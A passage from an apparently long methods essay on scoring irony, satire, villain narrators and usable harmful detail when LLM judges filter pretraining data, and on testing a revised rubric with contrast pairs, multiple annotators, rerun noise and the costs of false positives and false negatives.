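De Grazia and colleagues have annotators first decide whether a video is sexist, then let them mark irony or humour in either case. In one of their examples of sexist irony, the speaker says it is time to admit that "men hold social and legal privileges over women". He then lists the privileges, such as longer prison sentences for the same crime. In an example of non-sexist irony, a speaker warns parents not to let a son play with dolls because people believe it might make him gay.

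Both speakers echo an opinion they reject. The first rejects the feminist claim that men are privileged, and the second rejects a prejudice about dolls. A judge that read the first speaker's opening sentence literally would pass it because it sounds feminist. A judge that detected the irony but took it as a sign that the sentence was harmless would pass it too. To score the sentence correctly, a judge has to detect the irony and identify which view the speaker is mocking.

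The annotators found, by majority vote, 23 videos with non-sexist irony and 10 with sexist irony. Even if most ironic videos are not sexist, a rule that excuses irony would have excused the 10 sexist ones. The counts are too small to generalise from, and they leave out any video that only one of three annotators found ironic.

Some jokes spread a prejudice without arguing for it. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model completed a joke with a pun on "bar" as a standard and as a place to drink. The joke works only if the audience already associates the Irish with drunkenness. It makes no claim about Irish people, and its author may have no opinion of them, but it repeats the association and rewards the audience for sharing it. Under the rewritten rubric, it might get a 1 or a 2 for Endorsed, depending on whether the judge hears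 contempt in it.

Dogra and colleagues also looked at satirical headlines that three models had written from serious ones. They had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, mark both versions for stereotypes and toxicity.

| Share of headlines marked | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, serious version | 8.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Stereotypical, satirical version | 18.3% | 13.8% | 18.2% |
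| Toxic, serious version | 81.7% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Toxic, satirical version | 89.0% | 86.2% | 77.8% |

The satirical versions contained more stereotypes for all three models, and the satires that people rated as funny were more likely to contain stereotypes than the rest. But the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with sets of only 82, 94 and 99 headlines, so the increases would be about 8, 5 and 9 headlines. Llama also marked only whether a headline contained a stereotype, not whether it endorsed one.

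The toxicity figures reflect the evaluator more than the satire. Llama marked more than 80% of the *serious* headlines as toxic, possibly because of the crimes and deaths that fill the news. A judge that marks nearly everything as toxic is of little use for measuring whether satire adds toxicity, and for Mistral the rate even fell with satire. Elsewhere in the study, an LLM judge marked about 35% of the models' jokes as toxic, while a specialised classifier marked about 71% of the same jokes.

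A rubric can handle much of this by recording irony in its own field and excluding that field from the Endorsed score. Spitale and Germani do something similar. Their tool scores each text for irony, and that score raises a "caution index" used to flag results that need careful interpretation. The caution index never changes the risk estimate. But for texts of up to 80 words, the classifier that estimates risk also used the irony score as an input, so irony may still affect the estimate directly.

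### Usable detail and pretended jokes

A text that condemns an act can still teach readers how to do it. A newspaper investigation into a poisoner might name the substance, explain where he bought it and give the dose. Endorsed should be 0 because the article is on the victims' side, but a reader could still use those details to copy the poisoner.

Raising the article's Endorsed score for this would be wrong, because the journalist doesn't approve of what he reports. The Shown score doesn't solve the problem either. Swift's pamphlet gets a 5 for Shown, though its recipes teach a cook nothing new. A technical page might get a 1 because it depicts no harm, yet give a reader everything he needs to cause it. The rubric therefore needs a third score, *Usable*, for whether a text gives practical help with causing serious harm that a reader would struggle to get elsewhere.

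The Usable score should cover procedures but not persuasion. The churchmen who welcomed Defoe's pamphlet could have used his lines about the snake and toad in a sermon, and any good parody of a bigot gives other bigots material in the same way. A villain in a novel also needs convincing arguments. If Usable covered persuasion, it would penalize much of the satire and fiction that the Endorsed score was meant to protect.

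The opposite case is a sincere text labelled as a joke. Suppose somebody writes a post urging his neighbours to drive a family out of the village, names the evening to meet, and ends with "satire, obviously". Under the rewritten rubric, that label isn't enough to lower the score, so the post should get at least a 4 for Endorsed. The label shouldn't raise the score either, because that would punish honest satirists for labelling their work. The judge should record the label in its own field so that the developer can check whether labelled and unlabelled texts with similar content get similar scores.

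A judge can test a label by removing it and reading the text again. If *A Modest Proposal* were labeled "satire", removing the label would change nothing, because the misplaced scruples and forbidden remedies would still show that it is satire. Without its label, the post about the family has nothing to suggest satire. But the test doesn't work for Defoe's 1702 pamphlet, which has no label and little else to show that he was joking. The test can't distinguish a perfect parody from a sincere text, whether or not the sincere text is falsely labeled as satire, because both contain the same evidence.

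Sometimes the writer has no settled attitude for a judge to find. *Irony poisoning* is a term for repeating extreme views as jokes until you no longer know which of them you hold. In 2018 *The New York Times* applied it to Dirk Denkhaus, a German who exchanged racist memes and Nazi greetings before he tried to set fire to a house where refugees lived. "I was joking" may be true of a post written early in this process but false of an identical post written later.

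The table shows how the separate scores would work. The judgements are by hand.

| Text | Shown | Endorsed | Usable | Calls itself a joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Modest Proposal* | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| The investigation into the poisoner | 4 | 0 | Yes | No |
| The post about the family | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Defoe's pamphlet, 1702 edition | 4 | U (0 or 5) | No | No |

### When the right answer is "undetermined"

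A good objection is that these cases don't show a limit of rubrics, because the rubric has a U for undetermined texts and a perfect judge would correctly give Defoe a U. In a dialogue in the 1703 collection, a journalist uses the same answer to taunt a Dissenter. He tells the Dissenter that he would look foolish whether he said *The Shortest-Way* was written for the Dissenters or against them, so he has to say "we cannot tell". The Dissenter has no grounds for that answer, because he refuses to read past the outside of the pamphlet. A judge should give a U only after it has weighed the words.

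There is also some evidence that a tool can flag the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Spitale and Germani divided their tool's estimates into six bands, two of which mean "uncertain". On 153 test texts, the published figures imply errors in about 41% of the uncertain cases and 16% of the others. A U from a well-designed judge could carry similar information, though these texts were examples of true and false claims and were not selected for satire.

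But a filter still has to do something with the document. Spitale and Germani started with 653 hand-picked texts, mostly from social media, and labelled 280 as false and 250 as true. They left out the ones they had marked "undetermined", presumably the remaining 123, nearly a fifth. That is sensible when collecting clear examples, but the tool's accuracy of about 79% doesn't cover the texts that the researchers themselves couldn't classify. A developer who drops every U from a test set will overstate accuracy in the same way.

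If the filter removes every text marked U, it removes parodies along with disguised contempt, and the more closely a parody imitates its target, the more likely it is to be removed. If the filter keeps every U, people can get contempt past it by making it ambiguous. Having people read the doubtful texts works on a small scale. But if one page in a thousand is marked U, a corpus of a billion pages has a million of them, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 42 people a year. Many of those pages would still be doubtful afterwards.

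Developers who can't avoid the choice can at least make it openly. Let p be the judge's estimate that the text is sincere, M the cost of passing a sincerely harmful text, and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is then the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If letting harmful text through is three times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with more than a 25% chance of being sincere. How bad each error is can't be determined from the text, because it depends on whether the corpus is for a children's tutor or a general model, and on what happens to flagged documents.

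Flagging does the least harm when the developer keeps the document and adds a comment, as Minder and colleagues do, because the comment can leave open whether the text is sincere. For the 1702 edition, the developer could write that the speaker calls for preachers to be hanged, that this would be monstrous if he meant it, and that the words alone don't show whether the author meant it.

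## How to test whether a revised rubric helps

Scoring four texts by hand can't show how a judge would apply the rewritten rubric to thousands of unfamiliar pages, so a developer should test it against the old rubric before switching. The developer can collect contrast pairs, have several people label each text's stance, run both rubrics on the same texts more than once, and count errors separately for each kind of text.

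### Collecting contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts with similar wording and opposite stances. Both texts in this invented pair begin the same way:

> The home collects the walking sticks at nine. It stops people wandering, and the night staff can get some sleep. Mrs Hale complained, so we took her slippers as well, and she has been much quieter since.

One text then ends, "Any home that is short of staff should try it." The other ends, "At the funeral her daughter asked me why we'd found her barefoot in the car park." The manager doesn't condemn himself in either text. But in the first he recommends his rule to other homes, while in the second the reader sees what it did to Mrs Hale. A judge that reacts only to the shared sentences will give both texts the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

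In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs of Hinglish sentences to test misogyny detectors. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other says that calling her that is wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. This is stricter than accuracy, because a model that flags everything gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. Two simple classifiers had similar accuracy, 85% and 83%, but got 71% and 59% of the pairs right.

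Test texts can contain superficial cues to the correct answer. Yadav and Bhardwaj examined an existing Hinglish dataset in which codes replaced offensive phrases. The codes appeared only in the comments labelled misogynistic, so a rule that just checked for a code scored 100%. The test set would have a similar problem if every sincere text ended with advice and every villain's story ended with a funeral. The developer should try a few crude rules on the set, such as flagging any text that contains "should", and rewrite the pairs if a rule gets well over half of the texts right.

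Pairs can also be too easy. A frontier model got every Hinglish pair right, so those pairs can reveal a weak judge but can't show which of two strong judges is better.

A test set for value scoring needs pairs of texts for satire, dark comedy and villain narrators. For example, a grieving family's jokes about the dead man could be paired with jokes that show contempt for him, and a murderer's monologue with a story that presents its murderer as admirable. The set also needs ordinary pages, because a revised rubric can change their scores too.

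The developer should hold back some pairs until the rubric's wording is final. Pairs written to the same pattern should all be held back or all be used for revision. On the existing Hinglish dataset, classifiers scored almost perfectly when similar sentences appeared in both training and testing, but their F1 scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93 when the test sentences followed patterns that weren't in the training data.

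### Why famous works make poor test items

*A Modest Proposal* and *Porphyria's Lover* are useful for explaining a rubric but poor for testing one. Any large model's training data probably includes many copies of both, along with essays that interpret them, so a correct score may come from memorization.

Models can react to a book without seeing any of it. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked models from six companies about 400 well-known books, giving only the title and author. People had formally asked American schools or libraries to restrict half of them. The models used warning language 8 to 15 percentage points more often for these books than for the rest. They mentioned sexual content in 78% to 97% of their answers about the challenged books, although only about 65% of those books contain any. The study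 counted mentions by keyword, so the figures probably include some answers saying that a book has no sexual content. Even so, a judge that recognises a title may be influenced by the book's reputation.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested memory more directly by giving nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and measuring how closely they reproduced the rest. Models that completed more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that the models were recalling answers, because stronger models may both remember more and reason better. But the completion test takes little compute, and a developer can run it on any text in the set.

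For *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark built mostly from historical texts, the researchers had models guess proper names from 16 books, choosing names that nobody could work out by logic. They also tried to avoid famous authors, and they published only a sample of their questions so that future models would be less likely to train on the rest.

The safest test items are new texts that the developer keeps off the web. Obscure published texts are also useful, because real satirists do things that a test writer wouldn't think of. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) also recommends less familiar works for testing how models interpret literature. The developer can keep a few classics in the test and report their results separately. If a judge gets 95% of the classics right but only 70% of new satires of similar difficulty, memory is probably raising its score on the classics.

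### Labels from several readers

The writer of a pair knows which text she meant as satire, but readers may disagree. Some might take the advice about walking sticks as satire too, because it is so cold. Several people should therefore label each text without seeing its partner or being told what the writer intended. The developer should keep every label, as the *EPIC* corpus does. If four readers in five agree and the judge disagrees with them, the judge has probably made a mistake. If the readers split evenly, U is the best answer.

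Three to five readers can show whether a text is clear enough to use, but describing how readers disagree takes more of them. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of texts on which groups of annotators are polarised, found little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per text. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits.

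Using another model to check the labels would be cheaper, but it may miss most of the labels that most people would reject. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical and the other isn't. On the English pairs, models asked to choose the better sentence agreed with most people about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But most people disagreed with the official labels on 19 of the pairs, and the models caught only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person caught 47%.

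The models' mistakes also made the test easier, because removing the pairs they rejected raised other models' scores. Across the English and French pairs, other language models did 18.9 percentage points worse on pairs that people accepted but the main checking model rejected. Those pairs tested grammar, but a model that misses deadpan satire might well reject deadpan pairs as mislabelled, and these are the most important pairs for testing a revised rubric.

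### Separating the rubric's effect from noise

A judge can give the same text different scores on different runs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output most predictable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this for judges that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

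An average can hide these changes. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran a GPT-4.1 judge on 500 prompts without changing anything. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts that another run had scored as a tie, compared with about 5% of those where the judge had a strong preference. In a corpus filter with a threshold of 3, the comparable cases would be texts whose scores vary between 2 and 3.

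To separate the effect of new wording from this noise, let D_old be the share of texts whose verdict changes between two runs of the old rubric, and D_new the same share for the new rubric. Let D_between be the share that changes between a run of the old rubric and a run of the new one. Yorke's measure of the effect is

excess = D_between − (D_old + D_new) / 2.

In one comparison, Yorke rewrote the judge's criteria to put accuracy first, and 26.9% of the outcomes changed. But 21.2% changed when the old criteria were simply rerun, and 19.3% when the new ones were, so the rewrite changed only 6.7 points more than the average rerun. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) also subtracts rerun noise, and records how many of the changes go from unsafe to safe. A stance instruction should move verdicts from unsafe to safe for satire but not for sincere harm.

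The format of the answer can matter more than the criteria. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, 41.6% of outcomes changed, although that prompt also left out some other instructions. The rewritten rubric puts four questions before its scores, whereas the *Safety Pretraining* rubric puts the score first. If the new rubric does better, the questions might explain more of the improvement than the criteria do. Testing a third version, with the old criteria and some preliminary questions, would help separate the two effects.

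Minder and colleagues found similar noise when they revised the prompt for a judge that grades the comments they insert into documents. Over about 50 revisions, the judge's agreement with human reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa for a single prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, nearly three-quarters of the total gain. They therefore tested one change at a time and ignored small improvements. They also rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. They call the figures illustrative because the reviews and guidelines were still changing. The figures are also only a guide for judges that score the documents themselves.

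Trying many versions of a rubric can make noise look like progress. Suppose 50 versions are equally good, and kappa for a single run varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 50 kappas would then be about 0.11 too high on average. The developer should therefore rerun the winning version on the pairs held back earlier. Minder and colleagues held back a quarter of their documents, but they had reviews of only 83 comments, which would leave about 20 for the final check.

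### Weighing the two kinds of error

In this invented example, a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 that are ironic or narrated by villains and 5,000 that are sincerely harmful. With the old rubric, the judge flags 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. With the new rubric, it flags 15% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Documents | Number | Old rubric flags | New rubric flags | Result of the change |
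|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic or villain-narrated | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 fewer false positives |
| Sincerely harmful | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 500 more false negatives |
| Everything else | 985,000 | No difference | No difference | None |

If F and M again stand for the harm done by a false positive and a false negative, the change prevents 4,500 false positives but adds 500 false negatives, so it helps overall only if M is less than nine times F. A developer who thinks missing a harmful text is three times as bad as losing a satire should switch, while one who thinks it is twenty times as bad should keep the old rubric, or lower the new one's threshold and test it again.

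Overall accuracy shows almost none of this. The old rubric leads to 6,500 errors on the ironic, villain-narrated and harmful texts, and the new one leads to 2,500. If both rubrics score every other text correctly, accuracy rises from 99.35% to 99.75%. That 0.4-point gain combines 4,500 texts no longer wrongly rejected with 500 more harmful ones accepted.

The developer should also report results separately for satire, dark comedy and villain narrators. If two-thirds of the 10,000 texts are satires and the rest have villain narrators, a rubric could wrongly flag 5% of the satires and 35% of the others, for an overall rate of 15%. Yadav and Bhardwaj's best classifier had an overall accuracy of 85%, but its accuracy on the five kinds of sentence ranged from 68% to 100%.

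Correlation with human scores can be misleading too. When Gupta and colleagues checked how Gemini marked explanations of satire, its marks for identifying the target correlated with those of three human annotators. But Gemini's marks averaged 1.98 out of 5, while the annotators' averaged 2.70. A value judge with a similar offset could rank texts much as people do and still put many of them on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

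### How many texts the test needs

The number of texts, n, needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e².

For an error rate of 15% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0025, or about 196 texts. To estimate separate error rates for satires, dark comedies and villains' stories, the developer needs 196 of each. If the judge catches about 80% of sincerely harmful texts, estimating that rate with the same margin takes about 246 such texts.

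With 50 texts, the margin of error for a 15% error rate would be about 10 percentage points. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), which used 50 items in each condition, could detect differences in annotators' agreement only if they were about 0.15 or larger. Running the judge five times on 40 texts doesn't make up for the small sample, because the repeat runs measure the judge's noise on the same texts. Pairs written to one pattern also provide less evidence than the same number of varied pairs.

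Even a fairly large test leaves the trade-off uncertain. Suppose the old rubric catches 225 of 250 harmful texts, and the new one catches 200 of those 225 and no others. The estimated drop in the catch rate is 10 percentage points, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 14. In the invented corpus, the ratio of the harm of missing a harmful text to the harm of losing a satire at which the two rubrics are equally good could then be anywhere from about 7 to 14.

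### How common these texts are

The break-even point also depends on how many ironic and harmful texts the corpus contains. If the invented corpus had 1,000 ironic and villain-narrated texts instead of 10,000, the new rubric would save only 450 of them and still let in 500 harmful ones. It would help only if letting in a harmful text were less than 0.9 times as bad as losing an ironic or villain-narrated one.

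Villain narrators are probably rare in web text. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) used small classifiers to score about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. One score, from 1 to 5, measured how far a passage presents events through a character's eyes. Most passages scored close to 1, even though the sample was chosen to favour narrative passages. The full corpus should therefore contain an even smaller share of stories told from a character's point of view, and villains narrate only some of those.

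These scores are less informative about satire, because an essay like Swift's may hardly read as a story. The invented figure of 1% for ironic and villain-narrated texts may be too high for a general web corpus. It may be too low for one with many books, since passages from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, scored higher for characters' perspectives. A developer can't look up a rate for fiction either, because documents classed as creative writing varied about as much in their narrative features as the whole sample did.

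In the audit by Minder and colleagues, the classifier scored 2.7% of documents as 3, 1.0% as 4 and 1.0% as 5. Claude's corrections imply that between about 0.45% and 1.8% of all documents would still score 3 or more, which gives a rough range for the share of harmful texts. The invented figure of 0.5% is near the bottom of that range. The range leaves out harmful documents that the classifier scored below 3 and may include some that only depict harm.

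A developer can estimate the shares of ironic and villain-narrated texts in the corpus by having people read a random sample. People can also read extra documents from books and forums, with each source then weighted by its size in the corpus. The texts for measuring error rates have to come from a deliberate search, because the random sample will contain too few of them. If they make up 1% of the corpus, finding 196 would take about 19,600 random documents.

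The other 985,000 documents in the example could still reverse the result. If the new rubric wrongly flagged an additional 0.5% of them, it would add 4,925 false positives, more than the 4,500 it removes.
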